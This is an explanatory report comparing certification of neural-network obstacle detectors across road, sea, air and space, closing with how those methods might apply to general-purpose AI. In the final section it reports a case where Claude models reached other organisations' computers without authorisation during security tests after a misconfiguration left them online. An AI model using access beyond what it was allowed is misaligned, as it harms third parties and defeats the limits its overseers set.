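Suppose a company designs a camera-based neural network that detects obstacles. It wants to use the network in a driverless taxi, a coastal cargo ship, a cargo aircraft that lands automatically, and a satellite that approaches another satellite to inspect it. The company trains a separate copy for each setting, because a network trained only on street images would be useless at sea. Suppose also that every copy misses one obstacle in 10,000. All figures in this example are illustrative, except the limits that regulators have set.

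### From missed obstacles to collisions

An encounter here means that something lies in the vehicle's path and the vehicle will hit it unless somebody or something acts. The expected number of collisions per hour is

C = λ × p × q × s

where λ is the number of encounters per hour and p is the chance that the network misses the obstacle, here 1 in 10,000. A second sensor also misses a fraction q of the obstacles that the network missed. Finally, s is the share of these double misses that end in a collision because nobody recovers in the time left.

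An assessor should be most suspicious of q. If heavy snow blinds both sensors, the second adds almost nothing, however well it does on a clear day. NASA learned this in April 2005, when its DART spacecraft bumped into the satellite it was supposed to approach. DART's collision-avoidance function activated, but it relied on the same wrong estimates of distance and speed that had caused the problem.

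### The taxi

The taxi has 20 encounters an hour, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a van stopping in its lane. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, misses 1 in 100 of the obstacles that the camera missed, and late braking prevents half of the remaining collisions:

C = 20 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00001

This is one collision in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would have one every five days.

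The company has to argue that the taxi avoids people and objects at least as well as a competent and careful driver would. The UN rules give no figure for that driver, but in a footnote to its 2022 rules the European Commission suggested 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. Makers may use another measure if they can justify it. If 1 in 100 of the taxi's collisions is fatal, the detector's misses alone cause deaths at the Commission's suggested rate, which also has to cover deaths from bad planning and faulty brakes.

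The Commission's rules also help to define a miss. When another road user cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left is more than

t = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking rate (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the time needed to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h, t is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. A detector that first reports the cyclist at 15 metres has therefore missed them for this purpose, even if a test of single images would count the detection as correct.

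The UN rules don't specify what the company must show about its training pictures, so a good assessor would have to ask for separate results for each kind of road user. Suppose the network misses 1 in 10,000 road users on average, but 1 in 200 wheelchair users. If 1 in 100 encounters involves a wheelchair user, wheelchair users would account for half of all the misses.

By the 3/r rule, confirming the miss rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, which 100 taxis would have in 15 hours of real driving. But the company also needs an independent record of what was on the road, because the camera's detections don't include the obstacles it missed.

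Nobody in the taxi is watching the road, and the fallback is to stop. Under the Commission's rules, a remote operator may approve a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, but may not drive the car.

### The ship

At sea, a vessel on a collision course appears every two hours. Radar misses 1 in 20 of the vessels the camera misses, mostly small wooden or fibreglass boats, which reflect radio waves poorly. At 12 knots the ship takes five minutes to cover a nautical mile, so the remote operator has time to react and notices four out of five of the vessels that both sensors miss. That leaves one collision every 2 million hours, or about three per 1,000 ship-years for a ship that sails 6,000 hours a year.

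The benchmark is a conventional ship. The detector fails if the flag State uses the hypothetical rate from the section on the IMO's code, one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years, but might pass if the flag State compares the ship with a badly run fleet.

The company also has to claim more than it did for the taxi, because under the collision rules the network must classify vessels as well as find them. A miss rate doesn't measure classification. An assessor's only guidance on training data is the Code's reference to auditable data sources.

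False alarms matter here because so much depends on the operator. Making the network more sensitive would help it miss fewer boats, but it would also mistake more waves for boats. An operator who gets 30 false alarms a night will soon stop checking them, and if the operator stopped catching anything, the collision rate would be five times as high. The IMO Code calls for alert systems that can limit the number of alerts, especially urgent ones (13.3). If nobody catches the problem but the ship detects that it has left its limits, it can slow down, hold its position or anchor.

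### The aircraft

Runways are nearly always empty. Suppose there is an obstacle on the runway in 1 of every 10,000 landings, and the aircraft lands once every two flight hours. The encounter rate is then 0.00005 per hour. A radar misses 1 in 10 of the obstacles the camera missed, and the pilot misses half of the rest:

C = 0.00005 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one collision in 4 billion hours, within aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The taxi's rate is 40,000 times as high, although its network misses the same share of obstacles.

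But the aircraft would be the hardest of the four to approve. The calculation assumes average conditions, but an airline would most want automated landing in fog. If fog raised the network's miss rate to 1 in 100 and the pilot couldn't see the obstacle either, the collision rate would be 50 times the limit. The company also couldn't confirm the network's miss rate in service, because collecting 30,000 real encounters would take 300 million landings, roughly eight years of all the world's airline flights. The company would have to put obstacles on closed runways and simulate the rest.

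Even a convincing number wouldn't replace software assurance. Hitting an obstacle while landing could destroy the aircraft, so a detector used as the only protection would need level A, where EASA doesn't accept learned components. SAE's ARP4754, the usual guideline for developing aircraft systems, may offer a way round this. If two independent functions must both fail before a catastrophe can happen, developers can build one to level A and the other to level C. The company could build the network to level C and pair it with a conventional radar detector at level A, if EASA agreed that the two were independent. Safety would then depend mostly on the radar, and the company might question whether the camera was worth the cost of certifying.

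EASA would ask for the most evidence about training data. Its Concept Paper already lists detecting debris on runways as a use case. The pilot supervises, and until around touchdown the fallback is to climb away and try the landing again.

### The satellite

During its five-hour final approach, the satellite encounters one obstacle, an antenna sticking out from its target. A laser rangefinder misses 1 in 20 of the obstacles that the camera misses. The satellite follows a path that would carry it past the target if its engines stopped, which prevents nine in ten of the remaining collisions. That leaves one collision in 10 million approach hours, or one in 2 million approaches.

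No regulator sets a limit for this. The operator and its customer decide what is good enough, and the owner of the other satellite will want a say. If they applied the FCC's 2020 collision limit of 1 in 1,000 per satellite, the collision risk of a mission with 20 approaches would be one-hundredth of that limit.

The training data would be the weak point. There may be hardly any photographs of the target in orbit, so developers train on computer-generated pictures, which rarely reproduce the harsh light and deep shadows of space exactly. In a 2021 competition run by Stanford University and ESA, entrants trained networks on computer-generated pictures of a satellite, then had to work out its position from photographs of a model under laboratory lighting. An assessor would want a test like that, although the photographs would still come from a laboratory rather than from orbit.

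Ground controllers could order the satellite to back away, but a ground station can typically contact a satellite in low orbit for only about ten minutes at a time. For the rest of the approach, the satellite has to decide by itself when to abort. Aborting uses fuel and takes time but rarely endangers anyone, so the company could accept far more false alarms here than in the taxi, where needless braking can cause a rear-end crash.

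| | Driverless taxi | Coastal cargo ship | Cargo aircraft | Approaching satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour (illustrative) | 20 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.2 during approach |
| Missed by the second sensor too (illustrative) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Not recovered in time (illustrative) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Collisions per hour (illustrative) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 10 million |
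| Claim | Avoids people and objects in its path | Finds and classifies vessels in time to follow the collision rules | Finds obstacles in time to abandon the landing | Never touches the target by accident |
| Benchmark | Competent and careful driver | Conventional ship | One catastrophic failure in a billion hours, plus an assurance level | Whatever the operator and customer agree |
| Training-data evidence | Whatever the safety case needs | Auditable data sources | Detailed objectives for coverage and labels | Set by contract, if at all |
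| Who judges | Approval authority; in the US, the maker | Flag State or classification society | EASA or the FAA | Operator and customer |
| Human's role | None while driving | Remote operator and master, ready to take over | Pilot supervises | Controllers, when in contact |
| Fallback | Stop | Slow down, hold position or anchor | Climb away | Drift past or back away |

### What happens when the company retrains the network?

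A year after approval, the company finds that the taxi's network often misses people carrying umbrellas. It adds pictures of them to the training data and retrains the network. In a test with a million obstacles, the old version missed 100 and the new one misses 80, but 30 of those 80 are obstacles that the old version found. Retraining can alter every weight, so the company will find those 30 only by repeating all the tests, including those unrelated to umbrellas.

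UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) contains the main rules on software updates for road vehicles. The maker must have an audited system for managing updates and must determine whether each one affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the maker releases the update. Otherwise the maker can release it without the authority's involvement. GlobalAutoRegs describes an identification number that shows which approval-relevant software a vehicle has.

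The maker therefore makes the first and most important decision, and the guidance for trained networks is inconsistent. One UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats any retraining as a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) is looser, recommending that updates should not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. The taxi's detector still has the same function, so the company could argue that 30 new misses in a million aren't a significant change, even if one of them is a cyclist.

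Governments are still working out how to handle updates. UNECE's *UN R156* (2026) proposes better guidance on assessing how an update affects compliance, but following it would be voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the group responsible for the driverless-car rules listed "system updates and thresholds" as future work.

Ships have a similar gap. The IMO Code requires an additional survey after major modifications, including updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software (5.2.2.4). An update could make a network miss kayaks without affecting any of these, though the list is only a set of examples, so the flag State could still demand a survey. The owner must also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change (8.2.5), but has to repeat part of the risk assessment only if the change alters that concept (6.4.2). A retrained detector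 that does the same job on the same route may not alter it. The yearly survey, which can include operating records, might then be the first time an outsider looks at the new version's performance.

Aviation is stricter. Under both European and American rules, a change to an approved design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, including reliability and operational characteristics. In Europe, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, while major ones normally go to EASA for approval. A new version of a landing detector would be hard to classify as minor. Developers must also analyse what a software change affects and repeat the relevant checks. For a retrained network, this means repeating essentially all the model's tests, although the company could keep its evidence for the old pictures if it hadn't changed them.

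A spacecraft operator can usually upload a new version of the detector without approval from anyone outside the project. The operator tests it on the ground first and ideally keeps the old version on board as a backup. A network with 10 million four-byte weights takes up 40 megabytes. Uploading it over a slow link of 64 kilobits per second would take about 83 minutes, or nine ten-minute passes over a ground station.

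The loss of Japan's Hitomi telescope shows why operators should treat uploaded data, including a network's weights, as carefully as code. In February 2016, controllers sent the telescope new thruster settings without checking them properly. When it began to spin a month later, it fired its thrusters using the wrong settings, spun faster and broke apart.

Waiting for approval also carries a risk, which can be estimated from the collision rates. The fleet of 1,000 taxis drives about 600,000 hours and has six collisions a month. If the new network would prevent a fifth of them, each month of delay leads to about one avoidable collision. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3 million hours a year would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of even one such collision in a year, so EASA can take its time. An equally slow road authority would do real harm, unless the old version could stay off the road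 in the meantime or the new one turned out to be worse than its test results. Regulators could reasonably let a taxi company release an improved network quickly if the company discloses every obstacle that the old version found and the new one misses.

### Which evidence can the company reuse?

Evidence about how the company develops the detector would be the easiest to reuse. The company can show all four assessors how it checks labels, keeps test images away from developers and records which data produced each version. EASA would want the most detail, so records prepared for EASA should cover most of what the others might ask for.

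The company can reuse some of its robustness tests. The same programs can add blur, noise or dead pixels to pictures, but the company must run them again on each copy of the network with that copy's own pictures. It also needs tests for conditions specific to each setting, such as dried salt on the ship's lens or radiation that corrupts the satellite's memory.

The pictures and the analysis of what happens after the detector misses an obstacle don't transfer between domains. Even moving the detector from a taxi to a city bus would cause problems. Standing passengers fall over if a bus brakes hard, so the European Commission's rules for vehicles cutting in assume that a bus with standing passengers brakes at only 2.4 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it then needs 3.05 seconds instead of 1.41, or about 42 metres instead of 20, and test results at 20 metres are very weak evidence of how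 well the detector works at 42.

The UK is considering a limited form of reuse for cars. An October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do for parts such as tyres and lights. An authority could then assess the system once instead of for every vehicle type. The paper warns that the requirements would be hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and legal responsibility could become unclear. If reusing an approval between two cars is difficult, a detector certificate covering both a car and a ship would be much harder to write.

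Common standards are a more realistic aim. The car industry's ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, the electronics standard that the IMO Code also refers to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on AI in vehicles has also reviewed ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety that isn't specific to cars. A shared standard would let the company organise its evidence the same way for several assessors, even if each applied a different benchmark.

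### AMLAS, a method for any domain

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method meant for any domain. It guides developers through six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case.

The company would begin by describing the obstacle detector's job and the safety requirements it inherits from the whole vehicle. It would turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres. In the data stage, it would argue that its pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It would then justify how it trained the model and test the result on pictures that the developers had not seen. Finally, it would show that the model still meets its requirements once running in the vehicle.

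Researchers have applied AMLAS to both space and road systems. Hawkins and colleagues worked with the satellite company Craft Prospect on a safety case for a network that detects wildfires from orbit, where the hazards include missing a fire and reporting it in the wrong place. They describe this safety case as the first to be fully developed for a machine-learning component. In Sweden, Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the complete safety case along with the software. They concluded that the learned component was safe enough, but only within a narrow set of conditions in a simulator.

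AMLAS seems to transfer well, since the same six stages worked for a car and a satellite. These results are much weaker evidence that it makes products safer, because neither project compared it with another method or followed a system through years of service. AMLAS doesn't set a pass mark, and regulators have been slow to adopt it. The IMO Code lists several risk assessment methods without mentioning AMLAS, and EASA has written its own objectives.

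The method also depends on first analysing the whole vehicle correctly, and SMIRK shows how much that analysis can change the result. Borg and colleagues treated needless braking as the main hazard because the human driver could still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but could do little about a sudden unwanted stop. They therefore added a check that rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something unfamiliar. In a driverless taxi, the same check could prevent the car from braking for a person the network had never learned to recognise.

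## Why did the four domains end up with different requirements?

The obstacle detector in the previous section missed one obstacle in 10,000 wherever the company used it. Yet the company would have to meet EASA's detailed objectives for the aircraft, make a safety case for the taxi under the UN rules, persuade the ship's flag State, and perhaps satisfy only a customer for the satellite. Differences in the danger to the public explain much of this variation. Other differences come from decisions that governments and companies made long before vehicles used neural networks.

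### Do bigger accidents lead to stricter rules?

Airliners face the strictest rules, even though airliner crashes usually kill a few hundred people a year and road crashes kill about 1.2 million. This suggests that authorities give more weight to the number of people who could die in one accident than to total deaths.

The rules for small aircraft support this. American guidance has allowed the smallest single-engine aeroplanes one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours, compared with one in a billion for airliners. If each failure killed all four people in a small plane or 200 people in an airliner, those limits would allow 4 expected deaths per million flight hours in the small plane and 0.2 in the airliner. The airliner's limit is therefore 20 times as strict even after allowing for the number of people on board. But small planes already had a worse safety record, and the FAA wanted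 their owners to be able to afford better equipment, so accident size can't be the only reason for the difference.

The fallback available to a vehicle, such as stopping, mostly explains what each authority wants the vehicle to do after a failure, not how much proof the authority wants beforehand. A taxi can brake to a halt in seconds and an aircraft can't stop in the air, which fits the stricter rules for aircraft. But a satellite can't stop either, and hardly anyone outside the company checks its steering software.

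The amount of operating data helps explain how much each regulator relies on service records, since taxis meet obstacles far more often than aircraft do. But the rules also affect how much data there is. Waymo has its long driverless record because the United States let its cars drive without federal approval.

### Same cars, different road rules

A German authority applying Regulation 185 would have to approve a driverless taxi first, while in the United States the maker would certify it. This difference probably comes from institutions, because the same taxi stops as quickly and endangers as many people in Munich as in Phoenix.

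Both systems are much older than driverless cars. The 1958 Agreement let European governments recognise each other's approvals of headlamps and other parts. Congress chose self-certification in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The US government has approved aircraft designs since the 1920s, when the young aviation industry wanted federal rules to help it win the public's trust. Congress's choice for cars therefore didn't come from a general American objection to government approval.

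California's freeway ban in November 2026 is an even closer comparison. Waymo's cars had the same fault in every state, but only California, which had issued the company's permits, ordered them off its freeways.

These comparisons can't show which institution matters most. For instance, American courts may partly replace prior approval, because injured people can sue for large sums. The comparisons also can't show which system is safer, especially as Regulation 185 hasn't taken effect, or why cars and aircraft face different rules. Neither the UN nor NHTSA sets detailed requirements for training data, so the choice between approval and self-certification doesn't explain why road rules contain so few requirements for it.

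### Same spacecraft, different phases

A single spacecraft faces different rules at launch, in orbit and on re-entry. In June 2023 the American company Varda launched a small capsule that made a drug in orbit. The FAA oversaw the launch, but no agency examined how the capsule steered in orbit. Varda needed the FAA's permission again to bring the capsule down in Utah. The FAA refused that September, and the capsule stayed in orbit until the agency granted a licence in February 2024.

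The capsule, the company and the country stayed the same, and the main change was whether the capsule could fall on someone. This comparison points to the public's exposure to a risk they haven't agreed to as the reason for the different requirements. Congress has largely barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating the safety of people who ride in commercial spacecraft, although companies must tell them about the dangers.

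But launch and orbit differ in other ways too. The main licensing agency for a satellite is often the FCC instead of the FAA. A launch lasts minutes and a satellite may operate for 20 years, so detailed supervision of a satellite would cost much more. The Liability Convention also makes it easier to claim for damage on the ground than for damage in orbit, which gives governments a financial reason to be strict about launches. That reason isn't independent of exposure, since the treaty's drafters were presumably thinking of people on the ground.

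The comparison also doesn't explain how strict a launch rule should be. It suggests why a government checks launches, but not why the limit is one expected casualty in 10,000 launches instead of one in 100,000.

### Why does the flag State matter so much at sea?

Aircraft and ships have similar certification systems under international law. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an aircraft is registered certifies it, and other countries recognise the certificate if it meets international minimum standards. The flag State does much the same for a ship. Treaties therefore don't explain why the rules for aircraft and ships differ in strictness.

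Shipowners have more choice, however. They can register a ship in a country they have never visited, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage. An airline usually registers its aircraft at home, because agreements on international routes generally require local ownership. Regulators of large markets can also ban airlines they don't trust, as the EU did with Indonesia's Lion Air from 2007 to 2016.

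The aircraft industry is also much more concentrated than shipbuilding. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so the FAA and EASA approve most of the designs, and other countries largely rely on their work. Shipyards build many different designs, often in small numbers, for thousands of owners, so a common standard of proof would be harder to write for ships.

A coastal State can't easily fill the gap. Under the law of the sea, foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through its waters, and it can't impose its own design rules on them unless those rules follow accepted international ones. Friedman suggests that an autonomous ship might lose this right, because its sensors could unintentionally gather information and so threaten the coastal State's security.

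Insurance has more influence at sea than in the other domains, because insurers normally expect a ship to have a certificate from a classification society. But insurance does little to explain why some domains are stricter than others, since airlines are heavily insured and still face the strictest rules. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, which are scarce for new learned software.

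### How did goal-based rules reach shipping?

A prescriptive rule specifies details of the design, such as how thick a steel plate must be, while a goal-based rule specifies what the product has to achieve and lets the maker choose the method. Britain did much to develop the goal-based approach. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens argued that Britain had too many detailed workplace safety laws, and that those who create risks should do more to manage them. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators prepare a safety case for each platform.

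According to IMO's *Goal-based standards*, its safety committee recognised in the 1990s that prescriptive rules couldn't cope with new ship designs. Classification societies, not IMO, wrote most of the rules for hull strength. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 87th session* (2010) reports that the Bahamas and Greece proposed in November 2002 that IMO develop its own construction standards. That month the Prestige, a tanker registered in the Bahamas and run by a Greek company, broke up off Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil.

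The proposal would have put IMO above the societies. Their association responded with "vigorous protests", BahamasB2B reported, but by May 2004 it had joined the Bahamas and Greece in a paper on the idea, according to MarineLink. In 2010 IMO adopted goal-based standards for large tankers and bulk carriers. IMO (2010) said this was the first time it would set standards for ship construction.

The goal is for a ship to be safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life. One functional requirement is that the hull should be strong enough for 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. A classification society then writes the detailed rules, including those for plate thickness, and IMO's auditors check that these rules meet the requirements. IMO has confirmed that the rules of 12 societies meet them.

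This lets a society change its plate rule when a better steel appears, without waiting for governments to amend a treaty. It also makes the society explain what the rule is for. Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce, because a port inspector can measure a plate but can't easily judge whether an unusual hull will last 25 years, and they apply more consistently across shipowners. But they work only when somebody knows enough to write them, and nobody yet has enough experience with autonomous cargo ships to specify how a neural network should detect a kayak.

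IMO therefore had good reasons to use goals in the MASS Code. But its audits of construction rules don't cover classification societies' guidelines for autonomous ships, so IMO doesn't check whether those guidelines achieve the Code's goals. IMO also wants goal-based standards to be specific enough to avoid differing interpretations, but the Code's definition of "intolerable risk" is circular, so it isn't specific enough.

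### Who has the expertise to check?

Goal-based rules need assessors who understand the technology, many of whom work in industry. ITF says the concentration of AI skills in the private sector is a challenge for public authorities. Shipping and aviation authorities both deal with a shortage of expertise by delegating some of their work to people outside government.

Classification societies began by serving insurers. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to record the condition of ships so that insurers could judge the risk. Governments later relied on such societies for official surveys too. Shipowners pay for this work and can switch societies, so each society has a reason not to be much stricter than its competitors. Courts are only a weak check. Spain sued ABS, the society that had classed the Prestige, for around $1 billion, and an American appeals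 court rejected the claim in 2012.

In American aviation, manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers since the 1950s, as the House Transportation Committee (2019) noted at a hearing on the Boeing 737 MAX. A unit of Boeing employees represents the FAA while on Boeing's payroll. They know the aircraft far better than most government engineers could, but Boeing can affect their careers.

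### What did the 737 MAX inquiries find?

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, the software whose repeated nose-down commands led to the crashes of 2018 and 2019. MCAS wasn't a learned component, but the inquiries into the crashes are relevant to any technology that a manufacturer understands better than its regulator does.

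The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's aircraft certification process, found that the FAA initially delegated 35 of the project's 93 certification plans to Boeing's unit and kept the rest. The FAA kept design approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years, so its engineers had the authority to examine MCAS thoroughly.

An international panel found that the FAA couldn't properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because the agency knew too little about what the system did (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

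The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* helps explain why. In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because doing so could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

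The rules didn't require Boeing to share that result. But in a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The inquiries disagreed about delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. The Special Committee found delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the international panel thought the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if FAA oversight is adequate. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that Boeing's unit wasn't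 independent enough.

The House committee's evidence is the most detailed, since it drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The Special Committee was asked to improve the process, not to find fault, but its evidence that the FAA kept control of MCAS for years is still a good reason to doubt that less delegation alone would have prevented the crashes. The agency needed to be told about the simulator test and to have engineers who would have recognised its importance. More government staff would help with that only if they got honest information, as California's DMV discovered with Cruise.

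The FAA also has weaknesses. In a draft internal survey that the House committee obtained, 49 per cent of responding FAA employees believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. A Senate Commerce Committee staff inquiry found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions even during the MAX's recertification.

Despite all this, the FAA still delegates work to Boeing. FAA (2026) announced that from 20 July Boeing could again issue the certificates confirming that each finished 737 MAX and 787 is safe to operate. Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA had issued them on alternating weeks, and the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. The test was sensible, but both sides knew about it. It also covered only the inspection of finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence of how Boeing's staff would judge a new design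 like MCAS.

### Did the formal rules make aviation safe?

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer argues that aviation's formal calculations are not the main reason airliners are so reliable. He points out that engineers support the one-in-a-billion figure by combining test results for separate parts, which requires assumptions they can't fully check.

The assumption that duplicate parts fail independently can be wrong. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Indonesia, though the crew restarted engines and landed. Tests are also imperfect. The FAA requires engine makers to fire dead birds into running engines, and experts still disagree about the right number, type and speed of the birds.

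Airliners' service records have mostly confirmed the predictions built on such evidence, although those predictions ought to be unreliable. Downer argues that regulators really base their judgement on how similar aircraft have performed. Manufacturers change designs slowly and adopt new technology, such as electronic flight controls, after military aircraft have used it. They also study accidents closely. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and designers learned to avoid sharp corners around openings in the fuselage.

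Learning from experience requires many flights of similar aircraft. Downer tests this with Concorde, which departed from the usual design and crashed once in about 50,000 flights, a far higher rate than ordinary airliners had. A single crash is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true crash rate runs from about one in 2 million flights to one in 9,000, and the lower end isn't far from an ordinary airliner's rate.

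The fall in American airline deaths is better evidence for him. The Special Committee reports that deaths dropped from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The one-in-a-billion target was already in place in 1996, so a change in the target can't explain the improvement. But the period begins with an unusually bad year, and better pilot training also helped.

Downer discusses two historians of technology, Edward Constant and Walter Vincenti, whose work suggests that such doubts matter little in practice. Engineers want things that work rather than perfect knowledge, and Constant observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most products but replies, it seems correctly, that small errors matter when failures must be extremely rare.

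A better objection is that Downer's idea of a stable design is hard to test. Slayton and Spinardi found that many engineers considered the composite materials in Boeing's 787 a radical innovation. Downer takes the engineers' view as a sign of how conservative the industry is. But if a successful change always counts as small, no successful airliner could count against his theory. The formal process may also deserve more credit, because it makes engineers search for single faults that could destroy an aircraft. Modern airliners have had both formal analysis and long experience, so it's impossible to tell from their record how much each contributed.

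The MAX also complicates the argument, because MCAS extended an older system whose 200 million flight hours of safe operation made a dangerous change look familiar. Downer acknowledges in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can never define a "light modification" perfectly, which leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement.

If Downer is even partly right, copying aviation's paperwork wouldn't be enough to give a car regulator aviation's safety record. Makers of driverless taxis are gaining experience quickly and learning from failures, but they often retrain the software. There is hardly any experience with autonomous ships yet.

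### Which explanations account for the most?

The requirements differ in nine main ways, and the table shows how many of these each explanation helps account for. The counts are rough because several explanations overlap and someone else might divide the differences another way.

| Explanation | Differences it helps to account for | Count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an accident and exposure of the public | Airliners' numerical target; checks on launch but not on steering in orbit; aviation's detail on training data; strict control of aircraft updates | 4 | UN and US road rules differ despite equal danger |
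| Legal structure | Approval or self-certification of cars; flag States' freedom to set the standard of proof; who must approve an update | 3 | Aircraft and ships have similar treaties but very different rules |
| History of accidents and reform | Approval or self-certification of cars; who does the checking; aviation's detail on training data | 3 | Explains why rules persist better than why they suit the danger |
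| Industry's influence and expertise | Who does the checking; flag States' freedom to set the standard of proof | 2 | Powerful aircraft makers face the strictest rules |
| Ability to stop safely | Different fallback states | 1 | Satellites can't stop, yet get little scrutiny |
| Amount of operating data | How much regulators rely on service records | 1 | Lenient rules also produce more data |
| Liability and insurance | Who does the checking at sea | 1 | Well-insured airlines still face strict rules |

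The requirements differ mainly because the public is more exposed to harm in some domains than in others. That exposure best explains how much proof an authority requires, while law and history better explain who has to be convinced, and when. Law and history are hard to separate because old decisions often survive as laws.

Some of the differences are accidents of history. Germany approves driverless cars in advance, while the United States lets makers certify their own, but nothing about the cars requires this difference. The FCC became the main authority for many American satellites because they use radio, not because of any expertise in steering software. Classification societies check ships partly because eighteenth-century insurers wanted to know which ones might sink.

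Aviation's exact target is an accident in this sense because it depends on the authorities' arbitrary assumption about how many catastrophic failure conditions an airliner has, but the strictness of its requirements is not an accident.

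## Which of these methods would work for general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The large language model that planned two drives for a Mars rover also writes software and answers questions from the public. Like a learned obstacle detector, it has weights that nobody can read or trace to requirements. In addition, nobody can list in advance what people will ask it to do.

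Vehicle regulators rely on an operational design domain, a human benchmark, a measured failure rate, a fallback state, audits of safety management, incident reports and a safety case. The methods for examining the company would work fairly well for general-purpose AI, but those that require knowing where and how people will use the product mostly wouldn't, unless somebody first narrowed the use.

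### What would the operational design domain be?

A landing camera can have an operational design domain (ODD) limited to daylight approaches to paved runways, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent limit. Users may ask it about a child's fever and then ask it to repair a payroll program, and its developer wants to sell it for both uses.

An operational design domain (ODD) does not work for a general-purpose model, but it can work for a product built on one, because the company that builds the product can limit what it is used for. For example, a hospital could use a product only to summarise discharge letters in English for doctors who know the patients. The hospital can collect letters to test it on, and ordinary software can reject other documents.

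Developers can at least limit what a model can access. If the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks using software tools, they can specify which files it may open and whether it can reach the internet. But they also have to check that the limits are in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

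### Which human should it be compared with?

Regulators can compare a driverless taxi with a careful driver because both do the same job. Testers can likewise compare a model's contract translations with a professional translator's. But no person does everything a general-purpose model does. An average over many tasks could also hide one at which the model is dangerous, as Waymo's good overall record hid its trouble with school buses.

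Human benchmarks also ignore scale. A pharmacist who misremembers a maximum dose endangers their own customers, while a model with the same error may repeat it to everyone who asks until the developer corrects it. The model could make fewer mistakes than pharmacists do and still cause a worse accident, because pharmacists rarely all make the same mistake at once. Human benchmarks would therefore work for single tasks if testers also look for errors shared by every copy of the model, but they would not work for the model as a whole.

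### What can 10,000 tests prove?

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 representative tests and it fails none of them. By the 3/r rule, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that limit allows

(3 / 10,000) × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000 failures a day

The true number may be far lower, but this test can't show it. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

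Running 3 billion tests may be affordable, unlike driving billions of miles. At an illustrative cost of one cent each, they would cost $30 million. In practice, another model would also have to grade the answers, and it might have the same blind spots. Making the tests representative is the more serious difficulty.

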